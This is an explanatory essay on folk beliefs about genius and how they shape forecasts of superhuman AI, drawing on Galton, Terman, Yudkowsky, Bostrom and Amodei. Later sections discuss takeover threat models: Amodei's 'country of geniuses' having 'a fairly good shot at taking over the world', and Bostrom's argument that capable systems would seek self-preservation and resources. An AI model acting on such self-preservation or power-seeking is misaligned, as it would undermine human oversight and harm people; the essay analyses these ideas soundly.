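# How folk beliefs about genius shape expectations of superhuman AI

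## What do people believe about genius, and where did the belief come from?

Genius means exceptional mental ability, or a person credited with it. In the folk picture of genius, great achievements come from rare individuals whose gift is general, produces new ideas through sudden insight, and requires no effort. Many of these beliefs are older than any attempt to study such people.

This picture of genius matters for artificial intelligence because nobody has yet encountered a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. People who try to imagine one need a model, and the human genius is the most readily available. The same model can also influence what they expect of takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Forecasters disagree about how fast that transition would be.

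### Four claims in one picture

Folk beliefs about genius combine four logically independent claims. The first is that great achievements come from single minds, so Newton gets the credit for the law of gravitation and his correspondents, rivals and instrument makers are overlooked. The second is that genius is general, so a great physicist could have been a great statesman if politics had interested him. The third is that genius works by sudden insight, with ideas arriving whole. The fourth is that genius takes little effort, because a genius learns from a hint what other people learn from years of practice. Someone can reject the fourth claim and still accept the third, for example by believing that Mozart worked very hard but that his music came in flashes. Applied to AI, the four claims describe a single system that is brilliant at everything, makes discoveries by sudden insight, and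 needs little data or experiment to make them.

The belief in a general gift resembles what psychologists call g, the common factor they infer from the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. But g is a much more modest idea, since a tendency to do well across mental tests is a long way from brilliance at everything. An IQ is a score on a set of such tests, scaled so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a unit of spread around the average, is 15 points. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and roughly one in forty-four scores above 130.

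### From guardian spirit to Romantic creator

The word "genius" is Latin, and in Rome it meant a guardian spirit rather than a talented person. The spirit joined a person at birth, stayed for life and connected them to the gods, as the historian Darrin McMahon explains in a passage from his book *Divine Fury* quoted on the website Farnam Street. The Greeks had a similar spirit, the *daimonion*, which Socrates spoke of as a companion and guide. On this view, remarkable people were lucky to have the spirits that accompanied them.

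*What Is the Genus of Genius?*, The Nation's review of the book, describes the long history that followed as a shift of genius from outside the person to inside. Early on, Plato suggested that the *daimonion* was the rational part of Socrates' own soul, some followers of Aristotle traced greatness to an imbalance of bodily fluids, and the Romans gradually merged the spirit with *ingenium*, a person's own nature. In fifteenth-century Florence, the philosopher Marsilio Ficino argued that the Aristotelians' melancholy and the Platonists' divine madness were the same condition.

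By the eighteenth century the change in meaning was complete, and Europeans began to treat certain people as geniuses. McMahon's essay for Nautilus, *From Isaac Newton to the Genius Bar* (2014), likens these people to saints. One contemporary wondered whether Newton ate, drank and slept like other men. Admirers removed three of Galileo's fingers when they exhumed his body in 1737, and during the French Revolution others made rings from bones they believed were Descartes's. McMahon suggests that geniuses emerged at this time because people wanted a substitute for a withdrawing God and the angels and saints who had mediated with him, and because the new talk of human equality provoked a search for natural exceptions to it. The reviewer in The Nation is not persuaded by either explanation, since many champions of genius still believed in God and much of the admiration came before arguments for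 equality had any political force. The change in meaning is therefore more certain than its causes.

The belief in sudden insight seems to have carried over from the older religious idea that inspiration is a divine gift. "Inspire" comes from a Latin verb meaning "to breathe into", and *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, a paper on why people object to AI-generated art, traces how the Romantics turned inspiration from a gift of the divine into a faculty of the artist. The individual creator then became the source of the work, and the spontaneous breakthrough became evidence of inborn genius. Sudden insight made sense when people thought ideas came from a god, and they appear to have kept believing in it after they stopped explaining it that way.

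Jean le Rond d'Alembert, co-editor of the French *Encyclopédie*, offered a rival account from the start. He held that a teacher could get almost any science into the most limited mind by breaking it into small enough steps. Great geniuses had only one advantage, which was that they needed fewer of the steps or ran through them quickly and almost unconsciously. On this view, the apparent leap is a rapid series of steps, and genius differs from ordinary thought in speed rather than in kind. The reviewer in The Nation fairly remarks that this "only advantage" is a substantial one.

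### Galton and Terman put genius on a scale

Nineteenth-century investigators looked for signs of genius in people's faces, skulls and family histories of madness. Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, used statistics instead. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), he called a man "eminent" if he had reached a position that one man in 4,000 attains. He argued that mental ability varies as height does, with most people near the average and very few far from it.

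To show how large the differences in ability were, Galton obtained the marks of Cambridge mathematics candidates from an examiner. Among the top 200 candidates across two years, 136 scored below 1,500 marks and one scored 7,634. The last man on the honours list in the top scorer's year had 237. Galton concluded that the best man had more than thirty-two times the ability of the last, and could tackle problems more than thirty-two times as difficult. This must be one of the earliest attempts to express the gap between good and great minds as a multiple. Examiners had assured Galton that marks were proportional to mathematical power among the lower-placed candidates and understated it among the top ones. But the multiple is shaky, because a ratio of marks depends on the choice of questions and the marking scheme at least as much as on the candidates' ability.

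Galton also stated the belief in a general gift very boldly. People "lay too much stress on apparent specialities", he wrote. He thought eminent men were widely gifted and had merely concentrated their efforts, and that to think otherwise was like supposing that a youth in love with a brunette could never have fallen for a blonde. His evidence was mostly biographical anecdotes, plus a few Cambridge men who had taken high places in both mathematics and classics. He admitted, awkwardly for his theory, that nobody came first in both any longer, because each subject now took too much preparation.

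Galton entirely rejected the folk picture of effort. His definition of natural ability included zeal and the capacity for "a great deal of very laborious work", and he described eminent men as driven by a craving for it. In the preface to the 1892 edition, he regretted the book's title and said that *Hereditary Ability* would have been better. He also ranked whole races by natural ability in that preface, and McMahon observes that much of the early science of genius rested on a belief that most people were inferior.

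Lewis Terman, a Stanford psychologist and admirer of Galton, turned the scale into a test that a child could finish in fifty minutes. He adapted a French test for slow learners, set its average at 100 and published the result in 1916. According to Stanford Magazine's *The Vexing Legacy of Lewis Terman* (2000), he believed that heredity alone determined the score, and he campaigned for the forced sterilisation of people with the lowest scores. He also began a study of the highest-scoring children, titled *Genetic Studies of Genius*, which treated a high score as the mark of genius before the child had achieved anything.

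By 1928 the study had 1,528 subjects, including a core group of 643 children with IQs of 135 or more, a level that about one person in a hundred reaches on today's scale. Two-thirds of the subjects earned bachelor's degrees, ten times the national rate, and in 1954 the men had a median salary of $10,556, against about $5,800 for American men in white-collar jobs. These results are harder to interpret because Terman wrote letters of recommendation for his subjects and had no comparison group.

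The study is now better known for the people it missed. None of the children in it won a Nobel Prize, but William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, whom Terman's assistants tested and turned away, later won the prize in physics. Nautilus' *Your IQ Matters Less Than You Think* follows this contrast with an "Oops!" The contrast counts against the idea that one childhood test can pick out future geniuses. But it is weak evidence that intelligence is irrelevant to great science, because Nobel laureates are so rare that a group of 1,528 would probably contain none even if a high score made a child many times more likely to win.

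### Einstein as the emblem

After 1945 scholars and scientists largely stopped using the word "genius". In *Where Have All the Geniuses Gone?*, McMahon (2013) gives several reasons, including the Nazi cult of Hitler as a genius, the disgrace of eugenics and the success of organised research. Bell Laboratories employed nearly 1,200 people with doctorates at its height, and a manager at the consulting firm Arthur D. Little said of group research that "supermen are not required". Scientists who avoided the word still made an exception for Albert Einstein.

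Einstein became the emblem of genius because the popular story about him fits all four claims. In that story, one man working outside the universities suddenly sees what the professors had missed. Relativity actually took longer and owed more to other people. Einstein's name now stands for cleverness of every sort. The brand name Baby Einstein, for example, is meant to suggest a bright child, not necessarily a physicist. The historian Amanda Foreman notes in *The Mystery of Genius* (2017) that National Geographic's 2017 television series *Genius* was about Einstein.

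McMahon thinks that the growth of teamwork made the lone creator more attractive to the public, because stories of individual achievement reassure people who have little power in a complicated world. If that is right, evidence about how research works will not by itself end the belief in lone creators. McMahon also argues that true reverence for genius is dying as people apply the word to football coaches and fashion designers. The reviewer in The Nation disagrees, citing people who were in awe of Stephen Hawking but could not have said what he had discovered.

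### What people believe when psychologists test them

Histories of this kind rely on what writers, scientists and propagandists left behind. Psychologists have since tested ordinary readers and working professionals, usually by changing one detail in a success story and asking them for a judgement.

Tsay and Banaji (2011), in *Naturals and strivers*, gave 103 trained musicians the profiles of two pianists with equal achievements. The profiles differed in only three sentences, which hinted at early innate ability in one and early motivation and perseverance in the other. The musicians then heard a 20-second clip attributed to each pianist, but both clips came from the same recording by one person. On a nine-point scale, they rated the "natural" 7.23 for talent and the "striver" 6.86, and they were slightly more willing to hire the natural (6.99 against 6.64). Yet when asked directly what matters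 in music, the same musicians rated training (7.83) above innate ability (7.08).

The gap in perceived talent is about a quarter of a standard deviation, so this is a small bias, not a disregard for effort. The musicians also thought the striver better able to overcome obstacles. More surprisingly, in a second experiment with 184 people, experienced musicians again favoured the natural, while people with little or no musical training showed no preference. In a third, with 549 people, each participant heard only one pianist, which removed the direct comparison. Experienced musicians rated the performance 6.16 when they thought the pianist was a natural and 5.50 when they thought the pianist was a striver. Less experienced participants again showed no such preference.

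Tsay and Banaji chose music partly because its standards are ambiguous, and they suggest that the bias may vanish where differences in performance are obvious. They report similar results from their later work on entrepreneurship, sport and dance. Expectations may partly explain the bias. Participants in the third experiment thought the natural had more room to improve, and Tsay and a co-author mention earlier research in Behavioral Scientist's *People Favor Naturals Over Strivers* in which the potential to be good often outweighed actually being good.

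In *Light Bulbs or Seeds?* (2016), Kristen Elmore and Myra Luna-Lucero suspected that the light bulb metaphor leads people to think of new ideas as rare events that come suddenly and without effort. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *What's the Big Idea?*, 345 people read one of three short passages about Alan Turing's idea for a computing machine. In one version, the idea struck Turing like a light bulb that had suddenly turned on. In another, it took root like a growing seed. Readers of the light bulb version judged the same idea more exceptional.

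The metaphor's effect on the inventor's reputation, though, depended on who the inventor was. Another 426 adults read about an invention in radio communication, attributed to either Hedy Lamarr or George Antheil. Describing the idea as a light bulb raised Antheil's perceived genius, and describing it as a seed raised Lamarr's. So people do not always rate sudden ideas above slow ones, and their stereotype of how a genius works seems to be of a man. *Who Can Have Good Ideas?* (Elmore, 2019) reports a later survey in which people who thought only geniuses have good ideas tended to have less faith in their own.

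One explanation for the appeal of the light-bulb image of genius is that audiences see the finished work but not the labour behind it. *The scientific study of inspiration in the creative process* presents this argument and then challenges it, because several studies have found that people who report more inspiration also produce more creative work. The feeling of insight also has some value as a guide. *The Aha! Glow*, which drew on the daily diaries of physicists and professional writers, found that physicists rated the ideas that came in an "Aha!" moment as more creative, and that those ideas gained in value over time. In laboratory puzzles with a right answer, solutions that came with a stronger feeling of insight were more likely to be correct. On open-ended creative tasks, however, people gave that feeling too much weight. The folk belief therefore exaggerates a real effect, at least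 for problems with a definite solution.

Beliefs about brilliance also differ between academic fields. In 2015, Sarah-Jane Leslie, Andrei Cimpian and colleagues asked academics in 30 disciplines how much success in their field depends on an innate gift. Disciplines whose members put more emphasis on brilliance awarded a smaller share of their doctorates to women. They proposed that a culture that pictures genius as male discourages women from entering fields that seem to require it.

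Ginther and Kahn soon challenged that explanation in *Comment on "Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines"*. They added each field's graduate admission test scores to the analysis and found that mathematical content accounted for the gaps, while beliefs about innate ability no longer mattered. Cimpian and Leslie replied in *Response to Comment on "Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions"* that the added measures overlapped so heavily, at more than 100 times the recommended limit, that the analysis could not separate their effects. In analyses without that fault, they wrote, the beliefs still predicted the gaps. The dispute is hard to settle with only 30 fields and no experiment. But both sides accepted the finding relevant to folk beliefs about genius, that academics in different fields differ in how much they think brilliance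 matters.

People do not always favour brilliance over work. Burgmer, Forstmann and Stavrova (2019) ran seven studies with 1,463 people, who read about one person supplying an idea and another doing the work of turning it into a product. Asked who deserved the ownership and the money, adults favoured the person who did the work, and in one study they did so even when they had supplied the idea themselves. These were judgements about fair payment, not talent, and people may well reward work while admiring talent more. Tsay and Banaji found a similar split among musicians, who said that training was what mattered but then preferred the performer with natural talent.

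## Where does the picture of genius enter forecasts of superhuman AI?

Nearly all of the best-known texts on superhuman AI mention a genius, usually Einstein. Sometimes the genius is only an illustration, and the argument would be just as strong without it. In other cases the forecast depends on a belief about genius, and would be wrong if that belief were wrong. Authors do not always say which they are doing, and people who retell their arguments tend to lose the distinction.

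### Good's cleverest man

The oldest of these definitions dates from 1965, when the mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The neuroscientist Christof Koch quotes the rest of Good's argument in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* (2015). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

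The clever man in this argument serves only as a threshold, so it doesn't matter how he became clever or whether his ideas arrive in flashes. A machine that crossed the threshold would not closely resemble a human genius, because it would have to beat the best chemist at chemistry and the best novelist at writing novels, and no person has done anything like that. Good also set the threshold higher than his argument requires, since a machine that wrote bad novels but designed machines better than any engineer could set off the same intelligence explosion.

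Good's argument for an intelligence explosion relies on one part of the folk picture, the belief that great work comes from single minds. He compares one machine with one man, but computers are made by large groups of engineers who rely on other people's tools, factories and published ideas. A machine might be smarter than each of these engineers and still design worse computers than they do together. Running many copies of the machine could make up the difference, but then the explosion would depend on the copies as well as on how clever the machine is.

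Good's writing also contains a trace of the belief in creative genius. In a line collected on the website organism.earth, he wrote that machines were faster and more accurate at routine calculation, but that man had "the advantage in imagination". He was presumably thinking of the computers of his day, since an ultraintelligent machine would by definition surpass people at imagination too.

### The line from village idiot to Einstein

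*My Childhood Role Model* (2008), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes two scales of intelligence. The first shows intelligence as it appears in everyday life and runs from the village idiot to Einstein. On the second, which Yudkowsky thinks is the right one for discussing AI, the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the low end, and the scale continues far beyond Einstein.

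He bases this on anatomy. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and their brains differ only in minor tuning. A chimpanzee's brain differs much more from either of theirs. He adds that a chimpanzee could not tell the two men apart.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected when he saw the chart at the 2006 Singularity Summit. "I think Einstein should be way off on the right," he said, by Yudkowsky's account. Yudkowsky was speechless, partly because Hofstadter was one of his childhood heroes. Yudkowsky thought the right-hand side was for things like a "Jupiter Brain", a computer the size of a planet. He blamed the disagreement on a cultural gap, since he had encountered such minds in science fiction at the age of twelve. He admits that this is the fallacy of generalising from fictional evidence, but suspects that science fiction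 helps people imagine a world outside their own era.

That admission matters more for the long empty stretch to Einstein's right on the chart than for his place near the village idiot. Anatomy gives some support for putting the two close together, but the likeness of two human brains cannot show how much better a mind could be.

Hofstadter and Yudkowsky may also have been measuring different things, since the line has no units. Yudkowsky had in mind the distance between brain designs, and on that measure he is probably right that Einstein and the village idiot are close. If Hofstadter was thinking of what each could contribute to physics, then Einstein does belong far to the right, because the village idiot could contribute nothing. Similarly, a car with a loose ignition wire has almost the same design as one that runs, but it won't go nearly as far. The chart also assumes that minds fall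 on a single line, which the writer Kevin Kelly denies.

Yudkowsky reports a third version of the scale, which his colleague Carl Shulman noticed in the way some academics talk about enhanced humans. It runs at even intervals from mouse through chimpanzee, village idiot, average human, college professor and "transhuman" to Einstein, so it ranks even enhanced humans below Einstein.

### How Bostrom uses the chart

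In *My Childhood Role Model* the chart is mostly there to stretch the reader's imagination. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it a job in an argument. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the speed of a takeoff as a ratio:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. If recalcitrance halves and optimisation power stays the same, intelligence grows twice as fast. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. He thinks a slow takeoff is improbable, largely because he expects recalcitrance to be low once machines reach human level.

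Bostrom raises the possibility that forecasters will expect too slow a takeoff, and he draws one of several reasons from Yudkowsky's chart, which places the village idiot and Einstein close together. People regard anything less intelligent than a dull human as "dumb". An AI could therefore improve steadily past the level of a mouse and then a chimpanzee while observers saw no progress, and then seem to leap when it crossed the short distance between the village idiot and Einstein. Forecasters who took the apparent lack of progress as evidence of difficulty would overestimate recalcitrance, which is how hard it is to make the system more intelligent.

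The prediction that AI will leap from weak to outstanding human performance, such as Einstein's, assumes that crossing this range takes little design effort. The similarity of human brains is weak evidence for that assumption. AI's actual progress through the human range on particular tasks is much better evidence of whether it is true.

In other respects Bostrom relies on genius less than Good did. His takeoff begins when a machine matches a representative adult who has the information and technology available in a developed country. It ends when the machine vastly exceeds the combined intellectual ability of all humanity. Neither marker refers to a genius, and the second avoids the weakness in Good's definition because it compares the machine with everyone at once. Bostrom's shorter definition, in a piece for the website Edge, is closer to Good's. It describes an intelligence that "vastly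 outperforms the best human brains".

Several critics reject the picture of intelligence behind the chart. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a largely admiring review of the book, collects some of their objections. The economist Robin Hanson argues that "intelligence" is only a name for being good at many mental tasks because of many good mental parts, so there is no single place to improve it. If so, one project is unlikely to race ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson's argument attacks the idea of intelligence as a general gift, and it would count against a fast takeoff even if Yudkowsky were right about brains.

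Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, suggests that intelligence may have a limit because the complexity of problems grows exponentially, and that humans may already be at that limit. Whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. On this hypothesis, computers might become as clever as people, with quicker access to knowledge, but not go much further. Einstein would then be near the top of the scale for mathematical reasons rather than because people revere him. So expecting AI to level off near the best humans does not by itself show that someone holds the folk picture of genius.

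The computer scientist Ernest Davis questions the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater power. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, he observes that a much larger growth in brain size before humans appeared brought no comparable gain in power. He also notes that Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and people to the gap between people and mice, not the gap between Einstein and everyone else. The choice matters because people have almost complete power over mice, whereas Einstein's superiority in physics gave him no power over his neighbours.

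### Three forms of superintelligence, with and without Einstein

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Software that copied a human brain and ran 10,000 times faster could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The copied brain would not have to be a genius's, since any competent student's would be enough.

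A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform anything that exists now. Bostrom illustrates this with MegaEarth, an imagined planet with our communication technology but a million times our population. If a Newton or an Einstein appears once in every 10 billion people, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once, along with vast numbers of slightly lesser talents, and new ideas would appear very quickly.

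The conclusion assumes that discovery grows roughly in proportion to talent. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading guide, disagrees, noting that Europe produced Newton when it had fewer than 200 million people, and that the world now has perhaps a thousand times as many trained composers as eighteenth-century Vienna but not a thousand Mozarts. The commenter's explanation is that scientific communities can absorb only a little of what their members produce. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries, and that Newton's time and place are famous only because Newton was there. Under either explanation, MegaEarth would still make discoveries faster than Earth, but far less than a million times faster.

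The economist Glen Weyl argues in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, in the form of human societies. Bostrom partly agrees, writing that present-day humanity comes close to being a collective superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene. He avoids Weyl's conclusion only by measuring from the early twenty-first century. Neither man means a single mind here, so it is misleading to describe all talk of superintelligence as talk about a lone genius.

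The third form, quality superintelligence, sounds most like a smarter Einstein. It is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom explains it by comparison with animals rather than great scientists, because nobody has experience of intelligence above the top of the human range. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above us in intelligence as we are above elephants, dolphins and chimpanzees. He also points to people who cannot recognise a simple tune but otherwise function normally. Their condition suggests that ordinary minds depend on specialised circuits, and that there may be useful circuits no human has.

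Bostrom uses the picture of genius to argue that one brilliant mind can do work that many ordinary minds together cannot. His example is Marcel Proust, who alone wrote *In Search of Lost Time*, a novel he thinks an office building full of hack writers could not have produced. If such differences exist among humans, he reasons, there are probably problems that a superintelligent mind could solve but no number of ordinary people could. He expects these problems to have many interlocking parts and no steps that anyone can check separately.

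Bostrom uses the folk belief that one great mind can do what many lesser ones cannot as evidence when he compares Proust with an office full of literary hacks. A novel favours his case because it needs one voice and nobody can verify it chapter by chapter. The choice of hacks also helps him, since a team of good novelists would have been a harder test. He says only that some kinds of scientific breakthrough may "perhaps" be similar. His wider argument doesn't depend on the Proust example, because he holds that a superintelligence of any of his three forms could in time build the other two.

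Readers did not keep these distinctions. In his review for Scientific American, Koch explains quality superintelligence as Einstein compared with someone of very low intelligence, collective superintelligence as a team of Einsteins, and speed superintelligence as a mind that works out general relativity in an hour instead of the decade Einstein took. Bostrom did not define any of the three in terms of Einstein. Koch's first comparison also understates quality superintelligence, because the gap between Einstein and a weak human thinker lies within the human range, while Bostrom meant something like the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

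### School ages and a country of geniuses

More recent forecasts come from people who have worked at AI companies, who compare models to students and prizewinners. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, likened GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a bright high-school student. He argued that another step of the same size could plausibly produce models that do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

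Aschenbrenner used the school ages as labels for levels of effective compute, which he estimated separately. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. The labels still suggest that AI develops as children do, in all subjects together, which is not part of the estimate. In practice, a model may do better than most students in an exam and fail at something a small child finds easy. The sequence of levels does not depend on genius, though, because the level that matters most for takeoff is an AI equivalent to a competent researcher, which companies could copy many times.

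Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supplied the most widely repeated phrase, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It summarises his description of "powerful AI" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) repeats in full. He describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Its owners can run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together.

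The phrase "country of geniuses" summarizes the list in the definition, which would mean the same without it, but in the 2026 essay Amodei reasons from the phrase. He asks the reader to suppose that a literal country of geniuses appears in about 2027, with 50 million inhabitants, each "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist". He then asks what the national security adviser of a major state should worry about. One of his answers is that the country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, and he spends much of what follows on how likely AI is to make that choice.

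Amodei drops part of the folk picture. He imagines a population of geniuses rather than a single mind, and he allows that slow physical processes may hold them back despite their intelligence. But he keeps the belief in a general gift and extends it to more fields. His definition lists mostly scientific and technical fields, but when he discusses a takeover, the geniuses divide their efforts among software, cyber operations and other weapons-related skills, relationship building, and statecraft. This recalls the old idea that a great physicist could have been a great statesman.

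Amodei's definition requires the model to exceed the most capable humans at every task it can do through a computer. He is entitled to stipulate this, but it makes his conclusion harder to apply to a real system. Evidence that an AI does biology at the level of a Nobel laureate does not show that it can negotiate like Bismarck, and the danger Amodei describes depends partly on that ability. He concedes that the analogy with a country is imperfect, but only because the geniuses' motives could be far stranger than people's. He does not mention that their abilities might be uneven, or that millions of copies of one model might share the same blind spots, unlike 50 million separate people, although he does suggest that developers could train groups of copies for particular tasks.

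Amodei's image of a "country of geniuses" plays no part in his estimate of when powerful AI will arrive. He thinks it could be one or two years away, or considerably further, and he bases this on the steady improvement of models with more computation and the growing share of Anthropic's code that AI writes. The image instead affects how seriously readers take the consequences.

Amodei's readers also changed the picture. Fortune (2026) described a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. Amodei had made the larger claim that each inhabitant would be more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, which is more about ability than knowledge.

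### Einstein as a ceiling, genius as magic

Someone who believes the folk picture may expect too little of AI or too much. They expect too little if they treat Einstein as the top of the scale. An AI that matched him would then have almost no room to improve, and a forecaster would picture the future as the present with more and better physicists. The scale that Shulman noticed leads to this error, and so does Koch's version of quality superintelligence.

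The second error comes from treating genius almost as magic. If Einstein saw the truth by sheer brilliance, with little evidence and no long labour, then a much more brilliant mind should see almost everything. *My Childhood Role Model* offers a calculation in this spirit. If an important insight takes no more than five minutes, a person who sleeps eight hours a night has time for 5,760 of them a month. This counts only the moment of insight and leaves out the years of work that usually come before it. Yudkowsky says that humans cannot use themselves so efficiently because their brains are poorly designed. Another possible reason is that any mind, however well designed, may need preparation and evidence to make discoveries.

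Yudkowsky does not hold geniuses in awe, and said so at length in *Einstein's Superpowers* (2008). He writes that people confuse social status with research potential, and so talk about Einstein and Newton as if they had something sacred. Because Einstein is extremely famous, people assume that his potential was always as rare as his fame. Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who had met Einstein before he published would have noticed no such potential. He also thinks that if Einstein had picked a less important problem, started from the wrong angle or given up after a year or two, he would have been one more brilliant person who did nothing of great consequence.

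Contempt for the worship of genius can lead to very high expectations of AI. If Einstein had an ordinary human brain, slightly better tuned, and got his results by working for years on the right problem, then his work doesn't show the limits of thought, and much better thinking may be possible. Someone in awe of Einstein can expect little of AI, believing that he had a spark no machine will ever have.

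Yudkowsky suspects that most brilliant people fall short of Einstein through "no innate defect of brilliance" but because of the problems they choose and their lack of persistence. This is in some tension with his forecasts, because if it is true of people, extra brilliance might lead to less discovery than he expects. A commenter under the essay suggested that perhaps Einstein was clever enough to choose the right problem, see the value of persisting and recover from his mistakes. That would restore the link between intelligence and discovery, but it would also make Einstein exceptional again.

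### Does the history of the picture count against the forecasts?

Some critics argue that expectations of superintelligence are a cultural inheritance. The Cambridge philosopher Stephen Cave makes the most detailed case in *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), which traces a long habit of using mental ability to justify power. Aristotle held that some people are born to rule and others to obey, and that reason marks out the rulers. European colonisers later used the same argument to justify taking other people's land. Cave includes Galton and Terman, who rated genius on numerical scales, in this history and connects it to current debates about AI.

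Cave argues that people in a culture that has long seen the cleverer as natural masters will readily fear that superintelligent machines would enslave them. He thinks this may also explain why, as the researcher Kate Crawford observed, the loudest voices on the subject have been those of affluent white men. Their group has traditionally justified its position by claiming superior intelligence, so they have the most to lose to something more intelligent.

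This may well explain why people are so quick to fear superhuman AI. But it does not weaken Bostrom's argument for the danger, which does not assume that the intelligent have a right to rule or a wish to. As Brundage summarises it, almost any goal gives a capable system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. A critic would have to show that this claim is false, which the history of colonialism cannot do.

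In 2014 Stephen Hawking and three co-authors wrote that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence", and an open letter with some 8,000 signatures repeated the claim. Cave objects that it is false unless "intelligence" covers every human talent, and this objection would hold whatever the word's history. Even Galton thought that achievement also took zeal and hard work, and psychologists who study intelligence do not think their tests measure wisdom, leadership or creativity. If Cave is right, forecasters who expect more intelligence to bring more of everything civilisation offers have left out other qualities that are needed.

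In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, traces the idea of superintelligence back to Cold War strategists at the RAND Corporation. He follows it through Good and Yudkowsky to Bostrom, and then to company executives who, he argues, use it to attract money and avoid regulation. He calls the idea a cultural product of institutions in which "individual genius was fetishized over collective judgment".

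O'Sullivan gives no examples of this worship of individual genius, and the texts he names offer little support for the charge. Yudkowsky wrote an essay against such worship, and one of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence is a collective. The charge may apply better to the companies than to the theorists. O'Sullivan's political proposals do not depend on it, since he says that giving workers and citizens more control over AI makes sense whether or not superintelligence arrives.

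The usual reply to such arguments is that an idea's origin does not settle its truth. Philosophers call assuming otherwise the genetic fallacy. Chemistry, for example, owes a good deal to alchemists who hoped to make gold, but that is no reason to doubt the periodic table. Cave accepts the point, writing that the misuse of intelligence testing does not discredit the whole science, and he takes no side on whether that science is correct. In *AI vs IQ*, a book review, he says he used to be sceptical of the "singularity", the idea that machines will soon become unimaginably intelligent, largely because of the quasi-religious awe around it.

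If someone's confidence in a forecast comes from a familiar image of genius rather than from evidence, learning where that image came from is a reason to be less confident. This applies to sceptics as much as to believers, because the belief that no machine could have Einstein's spark and the belief that a machine with enough of it could do anything both come from the Romantic idea of inspiration.

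It is harder to tell whether the folk picture has changed anyone's forecast. Cave calls the continuing influence of the older beliefs his "assumption" and offers several of his connections as hypotheses. O'Sullivan argues from a history of institutions and ideas. Both rely on texts, which can show that an author used an image but not that the image produced the forecast. A more direct test would be to ask people who forecast AI the questions about innate brilliance that Leslie and Cimpian asked academics, and compare the answers with their forecasts. Even that could miss a real influence, because the average effect might be close to zero if the belief raises some people's expectations and lowers others'.

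## How far apart are ordinary and exceptional people in measured ability?

Yudkowsky and Hofstadter disagreed about where Einstein belongs on a line of intelligence partly because the line had no units. IQ doesn't provide them, because an IQ score is really a rank and can't be used to calculate how many times more able one person is than another. To get a multiple, researchers have to measure something else, such as speed at a task or output at work. Their results range from less than twice to more than ten times the average, and much of the variation comes from what they chose to measure.

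### Why IQ scores have no ratios

A modern IQ score shows where someone ranks among people of the same age. Test makers try the test on a sample of the population, rank the results and assign scores that follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. A score of 160 is four standard deviations above the average, and about one person in 30,000 reaches it. A score of 80 is one and a third standard deviations below the average, and about nine people in a hundred score lower. Because the scores are based on rank, someone who scores 160 isn't necessarily twice as intelligent as someone who scores 80.

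Ratios make sense only on a scale with a true zero, such as length, where a two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank. A day at 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as a day at 10, because zero Celsius is only the point at which water freezes. IQ has no true zero either. A score of zero would place someone 6.7 standard deviations below the average, where fewer than one person in 70 billion would fall, but it would not mean a complete lack of intelligence.

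Most IQ tests also report no score above 160, according to *IQ classification*, and test makers would need to compare tens of thousands of people to place anyone there with confidence. Even in general use, a quarter of people score about ten points higher or lower on another set of tests.

An "IQ of 1,000", a phrase people sometimes use for a future AI, has no defined meaning. On the modern scale, it would be 60 standard deviations above the average. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a score that high is about one in 10^784, and the top-ranked person among eight billion would score only about 195. Early testers defined IQ differently. They divided a child's mental age by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a six-year-old who did as well as a typical twelve-year-old scored 200. On that definition, a six-year-old with an IQ of 1,000 would do as well as a typical sixty-year-old,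 which is not what people mean by the phrase. A real test couldn't produce such a score either, because every AI that answered all the questions correctly would get the same top score, however capable it was.

### Wechsler's search for the human range

In *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), David Wechsler, the American psychologist whose name is on some of the most widely used IQ tests, used ratios to compare people near the top and bottom of the human range. He collected about ninety sets of measurements, on groups of roughly 200 to nearly 100,000 people. To avoid freak cases, he ignored the highest and lowest person in each thousand and divided the second-highest measurement by the second-lowest.

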